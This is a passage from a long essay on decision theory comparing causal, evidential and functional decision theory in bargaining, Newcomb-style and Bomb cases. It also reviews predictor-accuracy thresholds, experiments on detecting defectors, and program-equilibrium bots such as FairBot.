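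The same thing happens in the sequential button game. Suppose that B is an EDT agent, that A predicts B with 99% accuracy, and that A knows whether B will be able to see A's choice. If B can't see it, B's own choice is evidence about it:

- keeping the deal is worth 0.99 × 19/9 + 0.01 × 1/9 = 2.09
- taking is worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02

A blindfolded B therefore keeps the deal. Without the blindfold, B takes, A foresees this, and B's expected payoff is only 1.02. B would give up to 1.07 to avoid seeing what A has done.

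This counts against EDT but not against CDT. A CDT agent in B's place takes whether or not it can see, so it gains nothing from the blindfold.

The third argument is that FDT agents get more utility. They almost always find the box full, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they think it would be strange if we had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from people we love. They say the other two arguments get their force from this one, since they would plausibly endorse self-binding and blindfolds if those were important for getting more utility. So the case for paying depends mostly on whether FDT agents do better.

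### Who does better?

Schwarz replies that the answer depends on how one measures success. Suppose a hundred Bs keep the deal and a hundred take, each paired with an A who predicts with 99% accuracy.

| | How many find that A has given | Average payoff of those | Average payoff of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bs who keep the deal | 99 | 2.11 | 2.10 |
| Bs who take | 1 | 3 | 1.02 |

Keepers do about twice as well overall. But when A has given, a taker gets 3 and a keeper gets 2.11, and when A has taken, both get 1. So in each situation B can face, takers do at least as well as keepers. Keepers do better overall because A gives to them far more often.

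Schwarz grants that an engineer who wanted to build an agent that does well over its whole life would have reason to count this advantage, and that FDT might serve an entirely selfish agent better than CDT in the world as it is. But the engineer should not build an FDT agent for a world where someone gives FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents splendid ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes agents directly for their decision procedure. For example, one could invent a problem that rewards agents for using "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Newcomb's predictor and the driver respond only to what the agent will do, so anyone can qualify for the reward by predictably doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all fair problems, by which they mean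 those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma.

Decision theories differ on what an outcome depends on, and therefore on which problems are fair. Schwarz points out that for a causal decision theorist, the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT. FDT may win in many fair problems on some other reading of "depends", but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

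In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill adds that it isn't clear what is supposed to be winning. If the claim is about which theory it is best for a person to follow through life, the answer depends on the facts. If he knew what was in the opaque box and his daughter didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes. One commenter would still want his own child to follow FDT. MacAskill also says that the best procedure for a human brain would be a collection of rough rules rather than any of these theories, because nobody could do the calculations.

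Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, says more precisely that UDT "gets the most utility" in the sense that it has the highest expected value according to the agent's own prior. This is well defined for any problem one can draw as a tree of moves by a single player and chance. Such problems can't be unfair, because the tree shows what the player does but not how she decides.

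MacAskill objects that an agent's prior is a poor guide to what to do now. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He says that you should choose avocado by your prior. Demski replies that the best policy by your prior was always to eat whichever you turned out to prefer, so you should choose hummus. Demski is right, for the same reason that a UDT agent learns from the balls in Dai's urn.

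Demski's definition makes the claim precise but less surprising, because an agent that picks the best policy by its prior will do best by that prior. A causal decision theorist can ask why B should use this standard when B now knows more. In the comments on his post, Schwarz proposes testing which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, the takers in the table do better. Both sides accept the table's numbers but disagree about which column matters. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the better one, and the argument from utility doesn't prove that Demski's is.

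Another of Schwarz's cases is a stronger objection to FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT, he should have children. A CDT agent with the same father doesn't have them and is happier. The two sons do face different problems, since only the FDT follower's decision is connected to his father's. But the FDT follower still accepts misery for an existence he already has, much as the hitchhiker pays after reaching the city, even though nobody asked the son to do so.

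### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's main objection to FDT rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state of the world it is in and what each option would bring should choose the option with the highest utility. The objection doesn't depend on how anyone measures success.

He then describes a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated you to find out which you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise she put nothing there. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict your actions again.

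CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, even though you can see the bomb there, because if your procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would have been no bomb. Suppose that dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as it was for the hitchhiker. The policy of taking Right costs you almost exactly $100. The policy of taking Left has a 10⁻²⁴ probability of killing you, which is equivalent to an expected loss of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Left has the lower expected loss unless dying is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars.

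Schwarz has the same reaction to blackmail. He thinks that if you could escape ruin by paying a reliable blackmailer $1, once, you would be insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Demski replies to MacAskill that an FDT agent who sees the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. The loss doesn't show that the bet was unwise. He also thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers fare across that whole setup. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares MacAskill's objection to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

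The comparison leaves out that you can still choose which box to take, while the passengers and the gambler can no longer change their choice. MacAskill can agree that Left was a good policy to have and still ask why you should carry it out.

Some defenders answer that you might be the simulation. If so, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real you $100. One commenter on the post shows that this doesn't help someone who is selfish in the ordinary way. She reasons that if she is a simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she takes Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me". This matters for the button game, where A and B care only about themselves. The simulation answer also doesn't cover versions of Bomb in which the predictor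 simulates nobody.

### Is paying a debt like taking the bomb?

Several commenters on MacAskill's post pointed out that the hitchhiker violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she pays, because she is already safe and certain what each option will bring. B is in the same position once A has given, since "take" is certain to bring 3 and "give" 2. So the principle rules out keeping any bargain for the payoffs alone once the other side has done its part. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay has already given up the principle and can't use it to reject Left.

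But one can reject Left without the principle, because the cases differ. The hitchhiker's policy got her rescued, as it does for 99% of the agents who would pay, and the $1,000 is the ordinary price of rescue. Among agents who would take Left, only one in a trillion trillion sees a bomb, and she gets nothing in return for burning. Her taking Left is more like carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone. Gauthier's revised theory requires the hitchhiker to pay but doesn't require this agent to burn, because she would be worse off than if she had never committed herself and had simply paid the $100.

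The compromise this suggests, honouring the bargains that have paid off and dropping the rest, can forfeit gains, as an example from Vaniver shows. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, in which you win $2 if you call it correctly and lose $1 if you don't. The predictor will pay only if it predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Someone who would pay expects to gain 50 cents, and someone who would back out expects nothing. If you lose, paying leaves you $1 worse off than if you had never bet, so the compromise lets you back out. The predictor foresees this, so it would not have paid you even if you had called the coin correctly.

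Many ordinary bargains are partly bets. Gauthier's farmer, whose promise held only if his luck was good, had the same difficulty, and his neighbour refused to deal with him. To make such bargains, B must sometimes keep a deal that has turned out badly, when the only reason left to keep it is that it was a good deal beforehand. The same reason supports taking Left in Bomb. One could avoid taking Left by refusing to stake one's life on anything, or by limiting the rule to agreements one actually made, but neither limit follows from FDT or UDT.

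The extreme numbers may also distort our judgment. A commenter on MacAskill's post imagines a button that gives you $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. Most people wouldn't touch it, although they take far greater risks every day for less. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Paying $1,000 to avoid paying $100 still looks foolish, but not insane, and it is much closer to paying off a lost bet.

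### Judging the person and the act separately

MacAskill thinks a version of CDT can capture most of what is attractive about FDT. Academic decision theorists have mostly asked which acts are rational and neglected what sort of agent to be. His "global" CDT applies the causal test to acts, characters, rules and anything else one can evaluate, and in each case the right one is whichever maximises expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This will be so if the person faces many such dilemmas, or if other people can tell what she is like.

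On this view, B should be the sort of agent that keeps its deals, even though it acts wrongly each time it keeps one. Gauthier had argued that the act is rational because the disposition behind it is. MacAskill denies this. He also declines to call the result "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational when a rational disposition produces an irrational act.

He compares this with a familiar view about morality. A utilitarian may do more good by becoming someone who keeps promises without calculating each time. Utilitarianism is then the standard for whether an act is right, but not the method for deciding what to do. This works for B only as long as B doesn't use global CDT to decide. If B sits at the buttons and asks what would be best to do now, the answer under global CDT is "take", and an A who can foresee B asking the question won't give.

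Demski thinks that distinguishing these levels only makes the conflict between them clearer. He holds that the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts. MacAskill can reply that nothing guarantees this match, and that a theory requiring it implies that burning to death is rational. The two agree almost entirely about what B should be like, but they disagree about whether "rational" describes how B decides or what B does at the end.

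Global CDT also provides less support for cooperation when the parties press their buttons at the same time. It recommends a character based on that character's effects. If A merely reasons as B does and has never observed B, B's character has no effect on A, so global CDT gives B no reason to be cooperative, at least in a game they will play only once.

### One commitment, made in advance

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps FDT's recommendations but gives up the claim that they are rational. It starts with a blackmailer who predicts people almost perfectly. He can threaten to reveal something embarrassing unless you pay him $100, but making the threat costs him a little, so he does it only if he predicts that you will pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit beforehand to refusing, if you can. Since there are too many such situations to list,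 the post recommends a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver, although she wishes she could keep the $1,000 and may even consider paying irrational. On this view, decision theory covers which choices are rational, and commitment theory covers how to make our future selves act irrationally when that would help. The author thinks this should be easier to accept than FDT because it requires no claims about changing the past or about other realities.

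Wei Dai objected in the comments that this concedes too much. He thinks a central aim of theories like UDT is that we should simply do what is rational at all times, and he doesn't want to give up the word "rational" before someone has ruled that out. The post's author replied that one could treat deciding and committing as two sides of rationality. The author doesn't regard commitment theory as the final truth either, and recommends it mainly as a way for the two camps to agree about what to do.

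The author calls the great commitment tautologically good. This is true only in the sense that it is good to make whatever commitments it is good to make, which leaves open which commitments those are. One commenter asked whether he had just committed himself to demanding $9 whenever he had to split $10 with someone. In the button game, A could claim that it would have been good to commit to a deal worth 3.5 to A, and B could claim the same about the deal worth 8/3 to B.

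### Can such a commitment hold without outside force?

The post's author thinks it can. People tell themselves at night to get up early, and sometimes this makes them do it even though they don't feel like it in the morning. The great commitment would be a deeper change of the same kind, a sense of loyalty to one's past self. The author says it is an empirical question whether the commitment could survive a real bomb.

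Greene describes an everyday case where such a commitment fails. To get yourself out of the house, you make a deal with yourself to run only three laps instead of the usual four. But you know that after three laps you will probably decide that a fourth would be best, so you expect to run four, the deal no longer motivates you, and you stay at home. Greene doubts that stopping at three today would make you more believable, since you would know that you had stopped only to influence your later expectations, and could resolve to ignore them.

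When the commitment holds, it also matters why. In the post's imagined version of Bomb, the agent reaches for the safer box but stops because she would hate herself for betraying her past self. If that is what stops her, her utilities have changed, as in MacIntosh's remedy again, and she no longer faces the original dilemma.

Schwarz recommends something similar for building successful agents. He would give a CDT agent some concern for others, and perhaps enough pride to defy blackmailers, then let it maximise expected utility. It would cooperate with its twin because it cares about the twin's prison sentence. Both solutions may work very well in practice, but neither gives a reason to keep the deal to an agent that has made the commitment, still cares only about the payoffs, and wonders why last week's decision should matter. B needs no reason if it can't break the deal, but if it can, then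 either there is a reason to keep it, as FDT claims, or B will abandon the commitment once it thinks about it.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would not need to rely on loyalty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent with this ability would use it to stop following CDT in future dilemmas, but would still follow CDT in any Newcomb-like problem that had already begun. They take this as a further sign that CDT is the wrong theory, since they expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and consider it rational.

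The exception for problems already under way has odd results. Suppose B, a CDT agent, can rewrite itself at noon. One partner will study B in the afternoon and then choose a button. The other studied B in the morning and has already sealed its choice in an envelope. Both predict with 99% accuracy.

If the rewrite turns B into an agent that keeps this deal, the afternoon partner will probably give, and B expects 2.10, compared with 1.02 if it remains a taker. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the partner to give.

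Nothing B does at noon can change what is in the envelope. If the envelope contains "give" with probability *g*, an agent that keeps the deal expects (8/9)*g* less than one that takes. B therefore writes itself a rule to take from the morning partner. But that partner is a good predictor and has probably foreseen the rule, so the envelope almost certainly contains "take". B expects 1.02 from this bargain, whereas an FDT agent would have expected 2.10.

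The new B therefore honours bargains only with those whose forecasts of its conduct the rewrite can influence, and cheats anyone whose forecast came earlier, however accurate it was. It would cooperate with copies made of it after noon, because the rewrite also determines what they are like, but not with a copy made that morning. Demski's claim that CDT would select FDT over itself for later problems is right only for problems in which the prediction also comes later.

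Decision theorists call the rewritten agent "Son-of-CDT". The commitment theory post argues that people don't have to worry about it, because before they made the great commitment, nobody was studying them closely enough to tell whether they would make it or adopt FDT instead. That may well be true of drivers and business partners, but it doesn't help with a partner who has never studied B and only reasons the same way B does. The post treats this case as a separate question about the choice between CDT, EDT and their rivals, and suggests that either EDT or a version of CDT that allows for logical dependence can handle it.

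## How well must the other party foresee the choice?

Under FDT and UDT, B should keep the deal because A's giving depended on what B would do. That reason is weak if A can barely tell a keeper from a taker, and it disappears if A can't tell them apart at all. Most of the examples so far assumed that A or the driver was 99% accurate, which is far better than most people can judge a stranger. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a predictor's mistakes weaken the dependence between prediction and act without eliminating it. One can calculate how accurate the predictor must be for a given bargain.

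### The break-even point

Let *p* be the probability that the driver judges the hitchhiker correctly, and suppose the driver misjudges people who would pay exactly as often as people who wouldn't. With the same losses as before:

- paying is worth −$1,000*p* − $1,000,000(1 − *p*)
- refusing is worth −$1,000,000*p*

Paying is better when the driver's accuracy, *p*, is greater than 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The hitchhiker should therefore pay even if the driver predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) gives the driver an accuracy of 70%, which makes paying worth −$300,700 and refusing −$700,000.

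B needs a better predictor. In the sequential button game, A gives only if it predicts that B will keep the deal, and otherwise both take. Then:

- keeping is worth (19/9)*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + (10/9)*p* to B
- taking is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* to B

Keeping is better when (28/9)*p* is greater than 2, so *p* must exceed 9/14, or about 64%.

The two figures differ because keeping the promise requires B to give up a much larger share of what it gains. The hitchhiker pays $1,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000, while B gives up 8/9 in return for a "give" worth 2. In general, if keeping the bargain means giving up a fraction *c* of what the other party's performance is worth, the break-even accuracy is 1/(2 − *c*).

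| Bargain | Cost of keeping it (*c*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 0.001 | 50.03% |
| A always gives, B gives a third of the time | 1/6 | 54.5% |
| A always gives, B gives 8/9 of the time | 4/9 | 64.3% |
| Both always give | 1/2 | 66.7% |

The second deal is easy for B to keep, but it leaves A no better off than having no deal. If the two press their buttons at the same time, the correlation threshold of 4/9 found earlier corresponds to an accuracy of 72%. The required accuracy is higher in this case because B loses something by keeping the deal even when A has taken.

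A's two kinds of mistake need not be equally common. As before, let *k* be the probability that A gives if B would keep the deal, and *b* the probability that A gives if B would take. Keeping is better for B when *b*/*k* is less than 5/9. If a suspicious A gives to 30% of keepers and 10% of takers, B should keep the deal, even though A turns away most keepers. B has no such reason to keep the deal with an easygoing A who gives to 95% of keepers and 60% of takers.

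A must also decide whether its prediction is good enough to act on. A gets 8/3 from giving if B keeps the deal and nothing if B takes, but A gets 1 from taking, so A should give only if B is more than 3/8 likely to keep the deal. If A's predictions are exactly 9/14 accurate, then when A predicts that B will keep the deal, B is that likely to do so only if more than a quarter of the people A meets keep their deals.

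### A partner who would have trusted anyone

Suppose A gives to everyone who promises to keep the deal. B promises, so A gives, regardless of what B will do later. FDT and UDT both recommend taking, unless B's choice has some other effect B cares about.

This is a serious problem if the theories are meant to explain why we should keep promises. Most people think a promise to a trusting person binds at least as much as a promise to a suspicious one, and that taking advantage of someone's trust makes breaking the promise worse. Under FDT and UDT, B's reason to keep the deal comes from A's ability to detect cheats, so B has the least reason to be honest with the partners who are least able to protect themselves.

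Gauthier's revised theory gives a better answer here. Under it, a B who promised sincerely should still keep the deal, because the promise led A to give and left B better off. FDT and UDT justify keeping it only if A's giving also depended on whether B would keep the promise.

None of these theories requires B to keep a bargain with someone B has deceived. Suppose B wins A's trust with forged references that would have looked the same whatever B intended to do. A's giving then depends on the forgery and not on B's later decision, so FDT and UDT recommend taking. Gauthier's rule permits it too, because breaking an insincere promise is compatible with having made it. A defender of FDT can reply, as Gauthier did to Parfit, that people are too translucent to get away with such deception, but this reply works only for agents who are bad at deceiving.

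B may not know what kind of partner it has. Let *t* be the probability that A trusts everyone, and suppose that A is otherwise a careful partner who predicts B with 99% accuracy. Judged beforehand, keeping the deal is the better policy as long as *t* is below about 55%. If careful partners are only 80% accurate, *t* must be below about 35%. B's uncertainty protects trusting partners. Once B can recognise them, its best policy is to keep the deal with careful partners and take from trusting ones, and an updateless agent can adopt that policy as easily as any other.

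B may still have other reasons to be honest. Future partners may hear what B did, or B may care about A. These reasons would also move a CDT agent, and the original dilemma excludes them. FDT adds only one reason of its own, that other people's treatment of B may depend on how B's procedure handles trusting partners, even if they never learn about this deal. Whether that outweighs the 8/9 that B gains by taking depends on the case.

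A defender could also say that FDT was never meant as an account of what we owe each other, and that someone who cares about honesty should include it in their utility function. That is a fair reply, but it means the duty to keep a promise has to come from outside the decision theory.

### People who say they reason alike

Two parties could try to create the dependence by telling each other that they both follow FDT. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an introductory post, suggests why this might seem to work. Like Hofstadter, it argues that two players who know they are both rational will choose alike in a symmetrical game, so they should both cooperate. If the possible sentences are zero, one, two and three years, each player only needs to be more than 75% likely to match the other for cooperating to be better. In the post's example the worst sentence is four years,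 which raises the threshold to 80%.

The argument assumes that the players know how each other reasons. A commenter on the post points out that someone's claim to follow FDT isn't enough reason to cooperate with them, because they could make the claim falsely and then defect. A taker can say "I reason as you do" as easily as a keeper can, and has at least as much to gain from saying it. If both say it equally often, A can't use it to judge which of them B is.

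People can also sincerely claim to follow FDT and be wrong. Someone who has just read about the theory might resolve to cooperate with all its followers, and then give to anyone who professes it. That person's choice doesn't depend on what the other party will do, so a genuine FDT agent who recognised this would take. To give each other a reason to cooperate, A and B must be able to check each other's claims, at least roughly.

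### A population of FDT agents

Topper tested how FDT agents would fare if they could do this only imperfectly. He simulated 10,000 agents who meet in random pairs and play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1.

Agents are of three types. Defectors, which stand in for CDT agents, always defect, and cooperators always cooperate. FDT agents calculate what to do from the payoffs, the share of each type in the population and a signal of the opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other two types at random. Topper also assumed that two FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice, and that they know this.

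If the three types are equally common, FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defect otherwise. Their average payoffs in the first generation are:

| Type | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| FDT agent | 6.8 |
| Defector | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 3.1 |

Much of the FDT agents' income comes from Cooperators. An FDT agent earns 9.85 on average from meeting a Cooperator and 6.7 from meeting another FDT agent. Topper included the Cooperators partly to show that FDT agents don't cooperate with another agent just because it is friendly. FDT agents treat Cooperators as B would treat a partner who trusts everyone.

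In each generation, every agent played 100 games. The program then copied 1% of the agents, tending to pick those with high payoffs, and removed 1%, tending to pick those with low payoffs. It also assigned a random type to 0.1% of the agents. Topper reports that FDT agents came to dominate, and that they usually did so with other payoffs too. But when the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate and did no better than Defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually took over.

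FDT agents also took over when Defectors began with a large majority, but only with mutation. Without it, the ratio of Defectors to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one. Topper says that the FDT agents started cooperating when the two groups were about equal. If so, mutation must have brought them to that point, since until then they behaved exactly like Defectors. This is puzzling because, by the paper's formulas, a 90% signal should make cooperation worthwhile once FDT agents are about 7% of the population.

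Topper ran a similar simulation of the transparent boxes, with 3,000 agents, a predictor who was right 99% of the time, and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. FDT agents took over so quickly that starting with only CDT agents made no difference. With these prizes, the formula above gives a break-even accuracy of about 53%.

Topper's evolutionary model doesn't settle the argument about rationality, though he hoped it would do so better than philosophy could. The simulation rewards average payoffs, so it can't show that average payoffs are the right test of an act, which is what causal decision theorists dispute. Nor does it test FDT's account of dependence, because Topper wrote the dependence between FDT agents into the program. A rule to cooperate whenever the signal indicates an agent of one's own type would have earned the same payoffs in the first generation without any reasoning about functions.

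The model also leaves out impostors, agents that send the FDT signal as often as FDT agents do and then defect. Its Defectors send that signal only 5% of the time. As long as FDT agents cooperate on the signal, an impostor would earn an average of 9.4 from each FDT agent it meets, while FDT agents earn 6.7 from each other. In a population of only these two types, impostors would spread until FDT agents made up five-ninths of it, and the FDT agents would then stop cooperating even with each other. Topper's result therefore depends on dishonest agents being unable to fake the signal.

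### Can people tell who will defect?

Topper thinks people are somewhat like his agents, because our faces and manner partly reveal our plans. Experimenters have tested this with the prisoner's dilemma. In the best-known study, published in 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 students talk in groups of three for half an hour. The students knew they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each other for a few dollars. They could make promises, but nobody could enforce them. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each partner and predicted what each partner would do. Their 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

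Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three further studies of this kind and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, one by Jeannette Brosig. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the same odds for someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. If both kinds of error are equally common, the odds ratio is the square of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy used above. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the odds ratio into *p*.

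| Study | Players | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) | 62% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) | 49% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) | 60% |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) | 67% |
| All six studies | 702 | 1,368 | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) | 60% |

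People can therefore foresee defection, but not very well. An accuracy of 60% is more than enough for the hitchhiker but less than the 64% that B needs, although the interval for the combined result, about 54% to 65%, includes 64%. The players also tended to predict cooperation too often, which makes B's position worse because a predictor who trusts too readily gives a taker more chances to profit.

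The accuracy is also too low to justify cooperating in the original experiment's game. A player there gained $1 by defecting, and the partner's cooperation was worth $2, so an FDT agent would need the partner to match its choice at least 75% of the time. Even if everyone cooperated exactly when they expected cooperation, the partner would match it only 60% of the time.

The studies vary a good deal, so the combined figure may not apply to other settings. Study 1, the one failure, had the largest groups. In study 3, which had the best result, the players would learn what the others had chosen. Knowing someone beforehand might help, but the evidence is thin. Brosig's few acquainted players predicted each other perfectly, while acquainted players in study 1 did no better than chance. Sparks and colleagues left out anyone who openly promised to defect, because everyone believed them, which would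 have inflated the accuracy.

Announcing the game before people talk may matter most for how well they predict each other. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students talked in threes for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. Each then decided whether to keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. They transferred it 66% of the time. When they guessed what their partners had done, they were right 109 times out of 206, and chance alone would have produced about 108.

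If the students never discussed the game, they had no promises or lies to judge. Their failure suggests that people can't spot a cheat just by looking. A may need to ask B about the deal, as Ekman asks the hitchhiker, before B's face reveals anything useful.

Even then, cheats may be good at seeming honest. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports another experiment, in which players could refuse to play with particular partners. To the experimenters' surprise, players more often rejected people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. If A chose partners this way, B would do better by planning to take.

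### What happens when people make promises?

The evidence that promises affect behaviour is stronger. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, a separate paper from the same year, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) compared three versions of their game. Some groups could promise to cooperate. Others could talk for up to half an hour but could not make promises about the game, and the rest had the same restriction but at most ten minutes to talk. The experimenters added a random amount to each player's total payment so that players could not work out from it what a partner had done.

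Across all 267 games, economics students defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. In the groups that could make promises, the rates were 28.6% and 25.9%. The experimenters also analysed the 207 players who had treated both partners alike, controlling for sex, year of study and subject. Compared with players in the ten-minute groups, those who had longer conversations without promises were 9 percentage points less likely to defect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who could make promises were 33 points less likely to defect.

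Later experiments tried to find out why people keep such promises. In a 2006 study, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had people play a game in which the second mover could send the first mover a message before either acted. Promises made first movers more trusting and second movers more reliable, and the experimenters attributed this to guilt about disappointing expectations one has raised. Christoph Vanberg tested this explanation in 2008 by secretly giving some players a new partner after they had made a promise. The new partner might have received the same promise from somebody else and so have similar expectations. People were more faithful to those they had promised personally, which suggests that they care about keeping their own word.

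These motives differ from the reason FDT gives. They change how much the players want to cheat, so a CDT agent with the same feelings would also keep the promise.

Players may also doubt that the game is a single encounter. They are often students at the same university who have just spent half an hour together, and Sparks and colleagues suspect that promises of anonymity don't remove every thought of future dealings. In *The evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used simulations to argue that generosity in one-shot games is a by-product of habits that evolved because people can seldom be sure they won't meet again.

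In the small-talk experiment, 87% of players' guesses about a partner's choice matched their own choice towards that partner. This looks more like FDT, as though players were using their own decision to predict the other's, but they guessed only after choosing. Manson and colleagues suggest that defectors may have told themselves their partners would defect too, or that people assume others are like them. The match therefore doesn't show that anyone cooperated because they thought a partner's choice depended on theirs.

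A better test would vary that dependence while keeping the payoffs and the promise the same. Some second movers would learn that their partner was good at judging honesty and had assessed them before giving. Others would learn that their partner gave to everyone who promised. FDT agents who cared only about the money would keep their word to the first kind of partner, if that partner judged accurately enough, and break it to the second. People who keep promises out of guilt or loyalty to their own word would have no such reason to treat the two partners differently, and might feel worse about cheating the one who trusted everyone.

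## What do programs that read each other's code show about keeping agreements?

People who have talked for half an hour predict each other only a little better than chance. Game theorists have also studied the opposite extreme, in which each party can see exactly how the other decides. In their model, A and B each submit a computer program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses which button to press. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

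### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced this kind of equilibrium, using John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had found equivalent programs in the 1980s, and later authors call such programs CliqueBots.

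A version for the deal from the back room would be: "If the other program is a copy of this one, give if you are playing as A, and give with probability 8/9 if you are playing as B. Otherwise, take."

If both players submit this program, A expects 8/3 and B expects 19/9. If either submits anything else, the other's program takes, and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the deal is a program equilibrium, even though nobody would keep it when pressing the buttons. Like the policies that UDT compares, the program covers both roles, so A and B can submit the same text despite their different payoffs.

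Tennenholtz proved more generally that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome of independent strategies that gives each player at least its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. In the button game, the minimax payoff is 1 for each player, the same as at the disagreement point.

These programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee described his as a formula in the theory of computable functions. The two programs use the same idea but would defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to anticipate each of them. Copy-matching therefore requires the players to coordinate before they exchange any code.

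A program can also simulate the other program to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that avoid this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copying the choice the other program makes in simulation. When two of these programs meet, some simulation in the chain eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that choice, so both cooperate.

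A player loses by cheating such a program if ε is small. Suppose A submits one and B considers a program that gives a little less often. Each percentage point by which B lowers its probability of giving raises B's payoff by 0.01 but also lowers A's probability of giving by (1 − ε) points, which reduces B's payoff by 0.02 × (1 − ε). B therefore does best by always giving if ε is below one half. For A, the corresponding limit is two-thirds.

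### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of simulations. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, as a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows. This result is harder to see because two outcomes look consistent. Either each proves that the other cooperates and both cooperate, or neither finds a proof and both defect.

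FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements about what a program does and about what Peano Arithmetic itself can prove. Let □φ be the statement that Peano Arithmetic can prove φ. Löb's theorem is then:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

In words, if the system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can prove the statement itself. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the claim sounds harmless for any statement. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove the claim for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

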